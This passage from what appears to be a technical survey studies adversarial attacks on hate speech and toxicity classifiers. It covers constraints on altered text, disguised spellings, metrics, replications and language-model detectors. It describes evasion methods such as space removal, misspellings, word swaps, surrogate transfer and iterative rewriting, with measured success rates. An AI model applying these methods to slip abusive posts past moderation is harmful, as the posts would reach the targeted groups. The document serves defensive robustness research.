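A grammar constraint can make the altered text less offensive. One of the original tweets used a vulgar adjective for a concert tour. Without the part-of-speech rule, the attack inserted a vulgar noun, which kept the vulgarity but was ungrammatical. With the rule, it inserted "lousy", which is grammatical but hardly offensive. Bespalov and colleagues recommend the rule because it produces correct sentences, but ordinary posts are often hard to read anyway. When Rusert and colleagues showed crowd workers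 50 offensive tweets, the workers rated 13 of the unaltered tweets somewhat difficult to read. They rated 13 of the altered tweets somewhat difficult and another two hard to read.

Some replacements only weaken the offence. If a slur becomes a common insult, readers may change the label from "hate speech" to "offensive". The change is then not label-preserving, but a classifier that calls the result benign is still wrong. ToxicTrap counts an attack as successful only if the classifier chooses "benign", so for this goal a looser condition makes sense:

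A(x) = {x′ : O(x′) is in R}

Here O(x′) is the label that people give the altered text, and R is the set of labels for posts that the platform removes. The weakened post would count as a successful attack on a platform that removes both hateful and offensive posts, but it would comply with the rules of a platform that removes only hate speech.

Asking people whether a text's meaning has changed does not settle whether it is still offensive. Rusert and colleagues had three workers compare each of their 50 altered tweets with its original. By majority vote, 31 kept the same meaning, 17 partly kept it and 2 did not keep it. One of the 31 had changed an accusation of rape to one of child abuse. One of the 17 had replaced a sexist insult with a variant of a racial slur, so the insult referred to a different group.

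### Changing the group named

Whether abuse counts as hate speech often depends on its target. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020) defines hate speech as abuse aimed at a protected group, or at people because they belong to one. Protected characteristics include race, religion, disability and sexual orientation. Many of HateCheck's 3,728 short test sentences are non-hateful but closely resemble hateful ones. For example, "Artists are parasites to our society" is abusive but not hateful under this definition, because artists are not a protected group. Replacing "Artists" with the name of a religious group would make the sentence hateful, though only one word would change and the sentence would be just as grammatical and fluent.

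Replacing one protected group with another keeps the label but changes the target of the abuse. Whether to allow this depends on the attacker's goal. Someone who wants to threaten a particular group gains nothing from threatening another, but the troll described by Gilmer and colleagues would be satisfied with either post. *PEACE 2.0* (2026), which describes a tool for detecting and answering hate speech, lists replacing named entities among the changes intended to preserve implicit hateful meaning. That may be safe for the name of a town where an event took place, but it is unsafe for the name of the group under attack.

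### Disguises that readers accept

Readers who share a hateful writer's views have little reason to mind visible changes to the text, and the people under attack can usually still read it. Gröndahl and colleagues assume that the attacker mainly wants readers to understand the message, even if it takes effort. They therefore allow removing all the spaces from a post, although the change is obvious. HateCheck likewise keeps the label "hateful" for sentences with swapped or missing letters, missing or extra spaces, or digits in place of letters. These categories depend on the script, so *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which extends the tests to ten other languages, had to adapt them for Arabic and Mandarin.

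In *NoisyHate*, Ye, Le and Lee (2023) showed crowd workers a toxic comment next to a version with one disguised word, and asked them to rate how well that word could stand in for the original. The workers accepted 78.4% of the 1,707 altered comments that remained after an attention check. Acceptance was highest, at 88.8%, for disguises that capitalise letters inside a word to spell a second one, such as "lie" inside the name of a political party, even though these capitals are meant to be noticed. Workers rejected more than 30% of the comments with missing letters or special characters. Ye and colleagues suggest that the lost letters made the original word harder to recognise.

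Recognition therefore seems to matter more than concealment, but the ratings do not measure recognition alone. The question combined similar meaning, similar sound and the ability to evade detection, and workers were also told to consider whether a person was likely to have written the word.

Suspicion still matters if someone other than the intended reader checks the post. A moderator may look more closely at odd spelling, and a platform can search for large numbers of posts that seem machine-made. Le, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Perturbations in the Wild*, compared misspellings that people had written online with those of TextBugger, an attack that generates misspellings by rule. Annotators shown both versions of the same comment more often judged the one with human misspellings to be closer in meaning to the original and more likely to have been written by a person. Some of them relied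 on what they had seen in Reddit and YouTube comments, so a disguise can be obvious to readers and still seem normal to them.

Changes to hateful text often don't have to meet the non-suspicion constraint for readers. If a moderator or filter also reads the post, a weaker version of the constraint applies, requiring only that the disguise be of a kind people use.

### Added words and edit limits

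Limits on overlap suit hateful text poorly because a writer can add a lot of text without changing the hateful part. Gröndahl and colleagues appended 10 to 50 randomly chosen harmless words to hateful posts. Ten five-letter words, each with a space, add 60 characters, about twice the 29 edits that DeepWordBug allows. Removing all the spaces from a twenty-word post takes only 19 edits but makes the post much harder to read.

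Gröndahl and colleagues allow ordinary words to be added to a hateful text because the text may still be hateful afterward, whereas adding hateful material to an ordinary text makes it hateful. A news article's topic, by contrast, can change when enough of the text concerns something else. They also assume that readers can tell where the original message ends and the filler begins.

Adding words to a hateful text can make it no longer hateful if the new words comment on the original ones. One HateCheck sentence has the form "Statements like '[group] are scum' are deeply hurtful." It contains a complete hateful sentence but condemns it. A rule that allows any addition would treat this as a disguised version of the hateful sentence, and would count it as an error when a classifier correctly labels it non-hateful.

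Such sentences are common in counter-speech, in which people answer or challenge hate. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) relates the problem to the philosophical distinction between using words to assert something and mentioning them to talk about the words or somebody else's statement. The study paired 1,826 hateful or misinforming statements with replies. The longest run of words that a reply shared with its statement averaged 3.4 words. Informal replies often lack quotation marks, so punctuation is not a reliable sign of a mention.

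Classifiers already make errors on this distinction. Perspective's toxicity score wrongly flagged 20% of the replies to hate speech, and GPT-4, then one of the strongest language models, wrongly labelled 9% of them hateful. Across both kinds of reply, GPT-4 made this mistake in 16% of the replies where it had confused mention with use, and in 5% of the others. Training a classifier to ignore every addition to a hateful sentence may make these errors more frequent.

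An overlap rule for hateful posts should allow long additions but exclude those that reject, question or report the hateful part. Applying this rule requires a human reader or a program that has learned to distinguish using hateful language from mentioning it, because character and word counts cannot capture that difference.

### What "label-preserving" means when annotators disagree

Suppose 95% of annotators call a post hateful, but only 60% call it hateful after it is altered. Under majority vote, both versions are labeled "hateful", so the change is label-preserving despite the drop in agreement.

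A probability label keeps the proportions. The altered post gets the label p = 0.6, and a classifier with score s has the loss

−p ln s − (1 − p) ln(1 − s)

This loss is lowest when s equals p. The table compares it with the loss under majority vote, for which p is 1.

| Classifier's score | Loss under majority vote | Loss under the probability label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.87 |
| 0.60 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
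| 0.95 | 0.05 | 1.23 |

Under a majority-vote label, the attacker wants to push the score down to 0.30. Under a probability label, a score of 0.95 gives a higher loss than 0.30 because it doesn't reflect the 40% of annotators who disagree. An attacker who maximises this loss may therefore choose a text that makes the classifier too confident that a disputed post is hateful, even though a filter would block that text.

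The meaning of "label-preserving" changes too. With p(x) for the share of annotators who call x hateful, a natural condition is

|p(x′) − p(x)| ≤ t

where t is the largest shift allowed. If t is 0.1, a change from 95% to 60% is not label-preserving, although the majority is the same. A change from 55% to 46% is label-preserving, although the majority has flipped. Majority vote suits a platform that must either remove a post or leave it up. The probability condition is better for checking that an alteration has not softened the post.

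Small panels make either test unreliable. If 60% of all potential annotators would call a post hateful, three randomly chosen annotators produce a hateful majority with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or about 0.65. If an alteration leaves that 60% unchanged and separate panels of three label the original and the altered post, the two majorities agree with probability 0.65² + 0.35², or about 54%. In the other 46% of cases, the labels differ only because different people labeled the two versions.

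In HateXplain, where three annotators label each post, Muhumuza and colleagues found disagreement on 50.5% of the test posts labelled hateful and 67.9% of those labelled offensive. If developers required every annotator to call an altered text hateful, about half of the hateful posts would fail before any alteration. With three annotators, the measured share who call a post hateful can only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, even if the true share is 60%.

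Muhumuza and colleagues also trained a classifier on probability labels, so that a two-to-one vote became 0.67 and 0.33. Its accuracy on disputed posts was 57.7%, almost the same as the 57.9% for the classifier trained on majority labels. Its average confidence in its wrong answers at the boundary between hateful and offensive fell from 0.71 to 0.65. However, they measured accuracy against the majority label, so a classifier scores the same whether it gives a disputed post a probability of 0.6 or 0.95.

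The choice of annotators can matter more than their number. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (2023) compared what American political groups judge offensive. Agreement between Republicans and Democrats was 0.34 on general comments, 0.05 on comments about abortion and −0.01 on comments about guns, where 1 is full agreement and 0 is roughly what chance would produce. Two panels could therefore disagree about whether a change to a post on abortion or guns preserves its label.

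Researchers can avoid much of this by starting from clear cases. Röttger and colleagues wrote HateCheck's sentences to have obvious labels, gave each to five trained annotators, and removed the few templates that caused disagreement. Agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.93. HateCheck leaves out humour because the people interviewed for it disagreed on when a joke is hateful. *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found a similar bias towards clear cases in a standard benchmark of offensive tweets, and found that classifiers scored higher on tweets with more agreement. Attacks on clear cases are easier to interpret, but they reveal little about the disputed posts that make up much of HateXplain.

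### Implicit hate, context and speaker

Many hateful posts contain no slur that a writer could disguise. Nearly all the machine-written statements about minority groups in *ToxiGen* (2022) are implicit in this sense. One HateCheck sentence has the form "I'd rather die than date [group]." A rule that protects abusive words would not cover this sentence, but deleting "die than" makes it friendly. *PEACE 2.0* includes random deletion and changes to adverbs of degree among its alterations for implicit hate. Both can alter the stance they are supposed to preserve, so people need to check the whole sentence.

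Sometimes a post is hateful only because of what it replies to. Yu, Blanco and Hong (2022), in *Hate Speech and Counter Speech Detection*, had annotators label 6,846 Reddit comments as hateful, counter-hate or neutral, both with and without the comment each replied to. Of the comments labelled hateful in context, 57.4% were also labelled hateful on their own, 34.2% were labelled neutral and 8.4% counter-hate. Of those labelled counter-hate in context, 18.7% were labelled hateful on their own. Different people labelled the comments in the two conditions, so ordinary disagreement must account for some of these changes.

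The definition can take this into account if the label depends on the preceding conversation c and the speaker s:

A(x, c, s) = {x′ : O(x′, c, s) = O(x, c, s)}

Whether a rewording is allowed can depend on the comment it appears under. An attacker can exploit this by replacing an insult with a remark that is harmful only when read under a particular comment. A classifier that sees only the remark can't tell the harmful use from the harmless one. Misclassifying the remark is still an error, but better handling of spelling or synonyms won't correct it.

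The speaker matters most for reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves to show solidarity or pride. Tedeschini and Fasulo (2026), in *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE*, note that the same word can be abusive or affirming depending on identity and context. They trained a model to guess from a text whether its author belonged to the LGBTQ+ community, and passed what it had learned to a second classifier. On Italian and Spanish posts, the second classifier was statistically no better than an ordinary one. Even if it had worked, an attacker could have tried to fool it by adding signs of membership to a hateful post.

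Members of the targeted group do not always agree on what is hateful either. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* studied a racial, a homophobic and a sexist slur, with 100 texts for each. Annotators from the targeted groups decided whether they would report each text as hate speech if its author belonged to their group, and whether they would if the author did not. Agreement between annotators was 0.18 for in-group authors and 0.15 for out-group authors, on a scale where 0 is chance. The study had only six to nine annotators per slur, recruited through networks of AI researchers, so the exact figures may not hold elsewhere. But an allowed set based on one label per text clearly leaves out differences that matter to these readers.

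Small changes can also alter who seems to be speaking. Replacing "we" with "you" before a reclaimed slur can turn a friendly remark into an attack. A test based on the number of changed words would count this the same as any other one-word edit, and a test that ignores pronouns would not detect it.

### Sets built from observed posts

Researchers can avoid guessing which disguises people would use by collecting those they have used. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database of such alterations, defines a collection for each text x:

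Pₓ = {x′₁, x′₂, …, x′_N}

The collection of allowed altered texts may include some that every classifier labels correctly. Researchers can therefore decide what goes in it before choosing a classifier, and test every classifier on the same texts.

Le and colleagues built a dictionary of this kind from over 18 million texts, including toxic comments and search queries. They looked for words that sound alike but have different spellings. Their program keeps the first letters of each word, ignores the later vowels and turns the remaining consonants into digits, with one digit for similar sounds. It also treats certain symbols as the letters they resemble. For a word w, the allowed replacements are

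G(w) = {v in the collected texts : code(v) = code(w) and Lev(v, w) ≤ d}

where Lev is the number of character edits and d is its limit. For example, "dirty" and "dirrrty" have the same code and are two edits apart. If both occur in the collected texts, the second is an allowed replacement when d is 2. Le and colleagues used a limit of 1 in their main tests, which excludes it even though people write it.

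In all, they extracted more than 600,000 forms. They also checked how many of the forms that other attacks generate for offensive words appear in real comments. On Reddit, at least 50 different people had used 51.6% of TextBugger's forms for five common offensive words, but none of DeepWordBug's. In 34 million comments on news sites, the shares for a longer list of words were 7.1% for TextBugger and 0.3% for DeepWordBug. Many of the forms these attacks generate are therefore rare or absent on those sites.

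Similar sound and spelling don't guarantee the same meaning, however. Ye and colleagues point out that the method can treat two ordinary words that sound alike, such as "maim" and "mam", as versions of each other. For NoisyHate, they therefore put forms from the dictionary into comments and asked workers to check the results. Of 2,120 altered comments, they excluded 413 because workers had not correctly located the changed word. The workers rejected another 368, which left 1,339.

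These comments are less natural than their origin suggests, because people wrote both the comments and the disguises, but not in this combination. Ye and colleagues first removed comments with non-standard words, which also removed any disguises the writers had used. They then replaced one important word in each remaining comment with a disguised form that someone had written elsewhere, favouring rarer kinds of disguise for variety. The workers judged the quality of the replacement but did not judge whether the whole comment was still toxic.

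To find words that help offensive tweets evade classifiers, Rusert and colleagues gathered 13 million deleted tweets and removed those that any of several classifiers flagged as offensive. They expected the remaining 8.5 million to include offensive tweets that classifiers had not flagged but users or moderators had noticed. The collection must also contain many harmless tweets, because people delete tweets for other reasons. The researchers used it to adjust a set of word vectors, and their attack chose each replacement from the 20 words whose vectors were closest to the original word's.

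Some of the new words were meaningless strings. To exclude them, Rusert and colleagues kept a candidate only if at least three different people had used it in the deleted tweets. This is a simple plausibility constraint, because a random typing error is unlikely to appear in three people's tweets, while a disguise that several people understand may spread.

To save time, they applied the rule only when the word to be replaced was missing from the original word vectors, which covered about 1.2 million words and other strings. These presumably included common abusive words, so replacements for those words could escape the check. The rule also does not test meaning, so three people could satisfy it while using a word in three different senses. One person with three accounts could satisfy it too.

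A threshold of three authors also excludes many real but rare forms. Suppose a collection contains tweets by a million people, and one person in a million uses a certain disguise. On average, the collection will include one author who used it, and the chance of at least three is about 8%. If five people in a million use it, the chance is about 88%. A lower threshold would include more rare disguises but also more accidental strings.

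Even a very large collection is incomplete. Of the forms that Le and colleagues' method produced for offensive words, 44.3% did not occur in the 34 million news comments, although people had written them elsewhere. Anyone can make a new form by repeating a letter, and Ye and colleagues expect new disguises to follow events and internet jokes. They add that the words themselves can become more offensive over time, so a collection needs new labels as well as new spellings.

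One remedy is to have a program imitate the observed attacks. *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it* (2023) did this for hate speech, among other tasks. Some of the generated texts were nonsensical and some had the wrong label, so people still need to check them. It is also harder for others to test classifiers on exactly the same set, because Le and colleagues kept their full dictionary private to limit misuse and offered access case by case.

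The disguised spellings people already use are best treated as the minimum set of changes to test. If a classifier fails on a spelling that many people use and readers understand, the failure is realistic. Success on these spellings is weaker evidence that the classifier is robust, because people may invent others. Developers can add broader kinds of spelling change and have people check a sample that includes forms nobody has posted yet. They should report the two results separately, since a single average would hide whether the classifier failed on spellings already in use or on possible future ones.

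## Measured failures of hate speech classifiers under attack

A single attack can produce several different percentages, depending on what researchers count. Suppose 100 of a site's 1,000 posts are hateful, and a classifier catches 80 of them and wrongly flags 20 harmless posts. An attacker then alters the hateful posts, and 40 of the 80 that the classifier had caught now get through, along with the 20 it had already missed.

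The attack success rate counts only texts that the classifier got right before the attack, so it is 40/80, or 50%. Accuracy under attack includes the texts that the classifier got wrong from the start. For the hateful posts it is 40/100, or 40%. For the whole site it is (40 + 880)/1,000, or 92%, because the attacker left the harmless posts alone. Some researchers instead report the F1 score for the hateful class:

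F1 = 2c / (2c + w + m)

Here c is the number of hateful posts caught, w the number of harmless posts wrongly flagged and m the number of hateful posts missed. In this example F1 falls from 160/200 = 0.80 to 80/160 = 0.50.

The measures can rank two classifiers differently. Suppose a second classifier catches only 50 of the hateful posts, and the attack makes it miss 15 of those. Its attack success rate is 30%, lower than the first classifier's 50%, but it now catches 35 hateful posts while the first still catches 40. In general, a classifier that catches a share a of the hateful posts before an attack with success rate s catches a share a(1 − s) afterwards.

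None of these measures shows whether the altered posts are still hateful. If readers judge only 30 of the 40 to be hateful, the classifier correctly passed the other ten, and the share of valid attacks is 30/80, or 37.5%.

### Unfamiliar data and simple disguises

Classifiers can fail badly on new data even without an attack. Gröndahl and colleagues reproduced seven classifiers from earlier papers, two that take characters as input and five that take words. The six classifiers with two labels had F1 scores of 0.70 to 0.86 on the dataset each was trained on, and 0.11 to 0.51 on the other datasets.

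This had little to do with the classifier's design and far more to do with differences in topic and labelling between collections. When the researchers retrained four designs on the same Wikipedia comments, all four scored between 0.85 and 0.87 on other comments from that collection. All the classifiers except the one with the very small vocabulary correctly labelled only 23% to 40% of offensive but non-hateful tweets.

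Gröndahl and colleagues then altered the hateful texts in six simple ways, which involved changing spelling, changing spacing or adding harmless words. They argued, partly from research on reading, that people would still understand the altered texts. The table gives two of the classifiers' F1 scores for the hateful class.

| Change to the hateful texts | Davidson and colleagues' word-based classifier | Character-based logistic regression |
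|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Extra spaces inside words | 0.18 | 0.75 |
| All spaces removed | 0.01 | 0.54 |
| Common English words added | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Removing the spaces from a post turns it into one unknown token for a word-based classifier, while a character-based one still receives most of the original letter sequences. Adding words hurt the character-based classifier more. Gröndahl and colleagues suspect that the word-based one was less affected because most of the non-hateful tweets in its training data were offensive. Ordinary words rarely indicate an offensive tweet, so adding them did not make the classifier label a hateful tweet as not hate speech. Which classifier is more robust therefore depends on which changes the attacker may make.

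An attack that removed the spaces and added one friendly word reduced F1 to 0.01 or less for every word-based classifier. F1 for the character-based classifiers fell from 0.75 to 0.52 and 0.55.

Rusert and colleagues later tried the same changes on newer classifiers. MIDAS, a vote among three neural networks, detected 66% of the offensive tweets in their original form and none after the spaces were removed. NULI, a fine-tuned BERT model that splits joined words before classifying a text, detected 61% of the original tweets and 67% after the spaces were removed. An alteration can therefore correct a classifier's error, so a reported drop in accuracy is the net effect of new errors and corrected ones.

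### Replacing the words that matter

Rusert and colleagues' own attack replaces influential words, partly with words from the deleted tweets described in the previous section. They tested it on NULI, MIDAS, vradivchev (another BERT model), a list of offensive words, and Perspective. Each time, they developed the attack on one classifier and measured its effect on the others. Their "accuracy" is the share of offensive tweets that a classifier catches.

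Before the attacks, the classifiers caught between 54% and 69% of the 240 offensive test tweets in one collection. The attacks lowered these figures by 11 to 46 percentage points. The largest drop was vradivchev's, from 69% to 23%, a loss of about two thirds of the tweets it had caught. The smallest was NULI's, from 61% to 50%, a loss of less than a fifth.

The attack also changed which classifier did best. When it used the words from deleted tweets and a greedy search, vradivchev fell from 69% to 32% on average, and NULI from 61% to 35%. Rusert and colleagues suspect that vradivchev fell further because it discards very common words, which leaves it little context when an attacker replaces the offensive ones.

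On a second collection, with 3,002 offensive test tweets, the classifiers caught 82% to 99% of them before the attack, which lowered those rates by 33 to 69 percentage points. The drops differ between the two collections partly because a classifier that starts at 54% cannot lose 69 points.

Crowd workers rated 50 altered tweets from this second collection and judged that 62% kept the same meaning. One attack reduced the share of tweets that Perspective caught from 97% to 47%. If the workers' ratings also hold for the tweets that got through, about 31 points of that 50-point drop came from tweets that kept their meaning. The first collection has no such ratings.

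The ToxicTrap attack by Bespalov and colleagues alters only toxic texts that a classifier has labelled correctly, and tries to make the classifier label them "benign". They fine-tuned BERT or its smaller relative DistilBERT to produce the three classifiers they tested, two on Wikipedia comments and one on Davidson and colleagues' tweets. When the attack used both word and character changes, its success rates were 99.3% and 98.8% on the comments and 72.2% on the tweets. The comment and tweet datasets differ in text length, labels and balance, so the gap is not evidence that the tweet classifier was better built.

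Small changes to the attack greatly affected its success rate on the tweets. When limited to synonyms, the attack succeeded 33.7% of the time with five candidates per word and 66.7% with twenty. In another comparison, which kept the rules for allowed changes fixed, switching from a greedy search to a beam search raised the success rate from 72.2% to 90.1%. The greedy search had therefore missed an allowed adversarial example for at least 17.8% of the tweets.

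An attack's stated rules may also differ from those it applies. ToxicTrap's stated limit is 10% of the words in a text, but in the tweets it changed 19% on average. The software presumably allowed at least one change however short the text was, and changing one word of a five-word tweet exceeds the limit. ToxicTrap's success rates count every text that passes the automatic rules, including the tweets in which a harmless word had replaced a slur.

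### Hate written by language models

*HATEBENCH* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested classifiers on texts that six language models wrote about 34 groups of people. Three of the researchers labelled the texts, and 3,641 of the 7,838 that they kept were hateful. Eight classifiers had F1 scores between 0.730 and 0.864. Becker and colleagues later replicated the study.

Scores were lower for texts by the newer GPT-4 than for texts by GPT-3.5. Perspective's F1 was 0.621 for GPT-4 texts and 0.878 for GPT-3.5 texts. Much of this difference came from false alarms. Perspective's accuracy on harmless texts was 0.463 for GPT-4 and 0.815 for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5.

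Shen and colleagues attacked 120 hateful texts that Perspective, OpenAI's moderation service and TweetHate had all flagged. Each classifier therefore started at 100% accuracy on these texts, and its accuracy under attack is one minus the attack success rate. They ran five attacks that change characters, words or whole sentences. TextFooler, which replaces words, had the highest success rates, 96.6% to 97.5%. DeepWordBug, which misspells words, had success rates of 72.8% to 78.2%.

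Three researchers then judged a sample of the altered texts. They counted a text as equally hateful if it was still hateful and still targeted the same group. Only 35% to 44% of the texts produced by rewriting whole sentences met this standard. TextFooler did better, but it sometimes replaced the name of the group, so Shen and colleagues ran a restricted version that could not change such names. The last column below multiplies the success rate by the share judged equally hateful.

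| Target | TextFooler version | Attack success | Equally hateful | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | unrestricted | 96.6% | 73.3% | 71% |
| Perspective | restricted | 85.2% | 95.4% | 81% |
| OpenAI's service | unrestricted | 97.4% | 92.6% | 90% |
| OpenAI's service | restricted | 95.5% | 96.2% | 92% |
| TweetHate | unrestricted | 97.5% | 85.7% | 84% |
| TweetHate | restricted | 95.2% | 100.0% | 95% |

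The restricted attack has a lower success rate against every target, yet it seems to produce more valid texts. This is possible because an attack stops at the first text that evades the target. An attack that may change the name of the group can stop at an invalid text and never find a valid one. The estimates are rough, because the researchers judged at most 30 texts for each attack and target.

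### The 2026 replication

Becker and colleagues repeated these experiments in 2026. They first asked nine language models for new texts. GPT-4, which had written hateful texts for Shen and colleagues, now wrote none. Two newer OpenAI models, GPT-5-nano and GPT-OSS, also wrote none. Mistral-Instruct was the only newly added model that wrote hateful texts. The new collection therefore shows how classifiers handle hateful texts from models with weak safeguards, most of which are several years old.

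On the original 120 texts, the attacks on Perspective and TweetHate gave nearly the same results as before. Most success rates moved by less than one percentage point, and the largest change was 5.0 points. The researchers then drew 120 other hateful texts from the original collection. On these, the average success rate across six attacks on Perspective and TweetHate was 6.2 points lower. (The paper's text names OpenAI's service in place of Perspective, but the published rates give this average only for Perspective and TweetHate.)

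Becker and colleagues suspect that the original texts were too easy to attack. Shen and colleagues had selected texts that scored at least 0.055 on OpenAI's service, but counted an altered text as a success if it scored below 0.37. Six of the 120 texts already scored below 0.37 before anyone altered them. These six probably did not inflate the success rate directly, because a published rate of 0.974 matches 111 out of 114 texts, which suggests that the software skipped them. But the low cutoff for selection may have let in other texts that scored just above 0.37. The sample also had a smaller share of texts written by models whose safeguards had been bypassed, 83% instead of 95%.

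Chance could explain part of the gap too. If an attack succeeds on 85% of texts in general, its success rates on two random samples of 120 texts will differ by more than nine percentage points about one time in twenty. Becker and colleagues found a statistically significant decrease across twelve comparisons, but these comparisons use the same two samples, so an unusually easy original sample could have raised most of the original rates together. Their conclusion that the original results were slightly too high is plausible, but the size of the error is uncertain. Even so, the attacks that did best on the original texts also tended to do best on the new ones, and most still succeeded on more than two thirds of the texts.

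OpenAI had meanwhile replaced its moderation model. On the original texts, the replacement, omni-moderation, compares with its predecessor as follows.

| Attack | Older model (2025) | omni-moderation (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepWordBug | 72.8% | 71.1% |
| TextBugger | 83.3% | 77.2% |
| PWWS | 90.3% | 86.0% |
| TextFooler | 97.4% | 99.1% |
| TextFooler, restricted | 95.5% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrase | 93.9% | 92.0% |

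Becker and colleagues report an improvement of about 0.05, which is the average size of the changes regardless of direction. Counting the one increase against the new model lowers the average improvement to 4.2 points, about half of which comes from the restricted attack.

The researchers consider the restricted attack the better test because its texts more reliably stay hateful. They checked ten texts from each attack on omni-moderation. All ten from the restricted attack were still as hateful as the originals, compared with seven from the unrestricted one. Omni-moderation may therefore have correctly passed some of the texts counted as its failures. Misspellings alone, the weakest attack in the table, still got 71.1% of the texts through. Eight of the ten that the researchers checked were as hateful as the originals, which suggests a valid success rate of roughly 57%.

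The replication also shows how much thresholds matter. To compare results on unaltered texts, Becker and colleagues mostly used the threshold that gave each classifier its highest F1. At that threshold, Perspective correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people and wrongly flagged 508 harmless ones, a pattern that did not appear in the original study. A lower threshold makes evasion harder but also flags more harmless posts, and an attack success rate on hateful texts does not measure that increase.

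### Transfer from a surrogate

Rusert and colleagues' results show how much less effective an attack is when the attacker develops it on a surrogate classifier. When they tested an attack on the same classifier they had used to develop it, the share of offensive tweets caught fell almost to zero. On other classifiers, it fell by 11 to 46 percentage points.

Shen and colleagues trained surrogates to imitate their three targets. The best imitation of Perspective gave the same label as Perspective on 95.5% of test texts. TextFooler then fooled this surrogate on 99.2% of the hateful texts, but only 47.1% got past Perspective itself. The high agreement is misleading because it was measured on ordinary texts, while an attack searches for unusual texts that the surrogate misclassifies. Perspective still classifies some of those texts correctly.

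Transfer rates varied widely with the pair of models. Against TweetHate, a surrogate based on BERT achieved 20.8%, while one based on RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, achieved 49.6%. TweetHate is itself a RoBERTa model, which may explain the difference. In their replication, Becker and colleagues found an even wider gap on the same texts, with rates of 20.2% for BERT and 59.7% for RoBERTa. Platforms that build on popular public models may therefore be easier to imitate, though results from one target are weak evidence for this.

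Access to a surrogate's gradients makes the surrogate easier to fool, but this does not always carry over to the target. In the original study, gradient access raised the transfer rate for all six pairs of surrogate and target, by between 0.2 and 4.5 points. Becker and colleagues also report an overall improvement, but on their new sample of 120 texts the rate rose for two pairs, fell for three and stayed the same for one.

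A transfer rate below 50% can still be a serious problem for a platform. The direct TextFooler attack on Perspective needed an average of 329 queries per text, while the surrogate attack submitted each finished text only once. Shen and colleagues suggest watching for long runs of nearly identical requests, which could expose the direct attack but not a surrogate attack at the posting stage. They therefore recommend looking for surrogate attackers earlier, when they collect the target's answers to train the surrogate.

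### Language models as detectors

Several studies from 2026 test general language models as the classifier. *EvoHarmBench* (Jian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used 5,002 Chinese posts that moderation on real platforms had missed until users reported them. A language model rewrote the posts over up to twelve rounds, using the detector's responses. A rewrite succeeded only if it evaded the detector and a language model judged that its harmful intent was still recognisable.

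The average success rate across seven leading models was 80.3% for fraud, pornography, advertising, spam and abuse combined. For abusive posts alone, the average was 62.5%, ranging from 46.8% for GPT-5.5 to 78.6% for GLM 5.1. People who checked a sample confirmed 83.8% of the rewrites that the judge had accepted as harmful. In most disagreements, people saw harm that the judge had missed, so Jian and colleagues regard their rates as conservative.

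The denominator in these figures includes every post in the test, even those that might have passed the detector without rewriting, so the figures are not attack success rates in the sense used so far. Posts that had already escaped one moderation system are quite likely to have passed unchanged. The posts also don't have to target a protected group to count as abusive.

*Harder to Defend* (2026) tested GPT, Claude, Gemini and Qwen3 on rewritten toxic texts in Chinese. Four kinds of surface change, such as replacing characters with others that sound alike, had average success rates between 63.6% and 68.1%. Surface changes contributed only modestly to the full attack, and most of the increase in its success came from making the toxicity more implicit.

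Language models also make many mistakes without an attacker. *On the Effectiveness and Limitations of Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested four models with downloadable weights on offensive language in Danish. With two of the prompts, F1 was between 0.13 and 0.46 on a test set where offensive posts were the minority. Telling the models to ignore misspellings and slang lowered their scores in six of eight cases. An attack success rate for such a model would leave out most of its failures, since it counts only texts that the model correctly flagged before the attack.

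The measures also differ between systems. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) tests GPT-5.1 and older classifiers on representative samples of posts. It reports precision and recall for GPT-5.1, which returns only labels, and average precision for the others, which return scores that can be ranked. *Baszta* (2026) tests a Polish safety classifier that gives each text several labels, and reports a "flip rate", the share of all label decisions that change after an attack. Replacing letters with digits gave a flip rate of 7.1% and lowered F1 from 0.496 to 0.415. The flip rate counts every label of every text, including labels that no attacker would care about, so 7.1% can look misleadingly mild beside a success rate of 70%.

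### Comparing the results

The figures of 46.8% for GPT-5.5 and 72.2% for the BERT tweet classifier do not show that GPT-5.5 resists attacks better, because they come from different languages, texts, attacks and denominators. Even with the same classifier and texts, the limits on allowed changes can greatly affect the result. In *Exploring the Adversarial Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2024) found that limiting the edits per step cut one attacking model's success rate from 96.7% to 45.4%.

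Comparing classifiers within a study is safer than comparing them across studies, if they were all tested on the same texts, under the same rules and with an equally thorough search for adversarial examples. The table shows how the main studies differ.

| Study | Classifiers and texts | Allowed changes | Check of meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gröndahl and colleagues | seven classifiers; tweets and Wikipedia comments | spaces removed and one friendly word added | argued from readability | F1 fell to 0.00–0.01 for word-based and 0.52–0.55 for character-based classifiers |
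| Rusert and colleagues | five classifiers; 240 offensive tweets | replacement words, chosen with a surrogate | workers rated 50 tweets from another collection; 62% kept the same meaning | share of offensive tweets caught fell by 11–46 points |
| Bespalov and colleagues | one BERT classifier; toxic tweets it had caught | word and character changes that pass automatic rules | automatic rules | 72.2% attack success with a greedy search, 90.1% with a beam search |
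| Struppek and colleagues | one BERT classifier; 643 hateful tweets | edits by a language model, with or without a limit per step | researchers inspected examples; some unlimited rewrites reversed the meaning | 45.4% success with the limit, 96.7% without |
| Shen and colleagues | three classifiers; 120 machine-written texts that all three had flagged | word replacements that leave group names alone | three researchers; 95–100% equally hateful | 85.2–95.5% attack success |
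| Becker and colleagues | omni-moderation; the same 120 texts | the same restricted replacements | ten texts, all equally hateful | 82.5% attack success |
| Jian and colleagues | seven language models; abusive Chinese posts that had escaped moderation | repeated rewriting that keeps the harmful intent recognisable | a language model, checked against people | 46.8–78.6% of all rewrites passed and stayed recognisable |

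## Training and certifying classifiers against an allowed set

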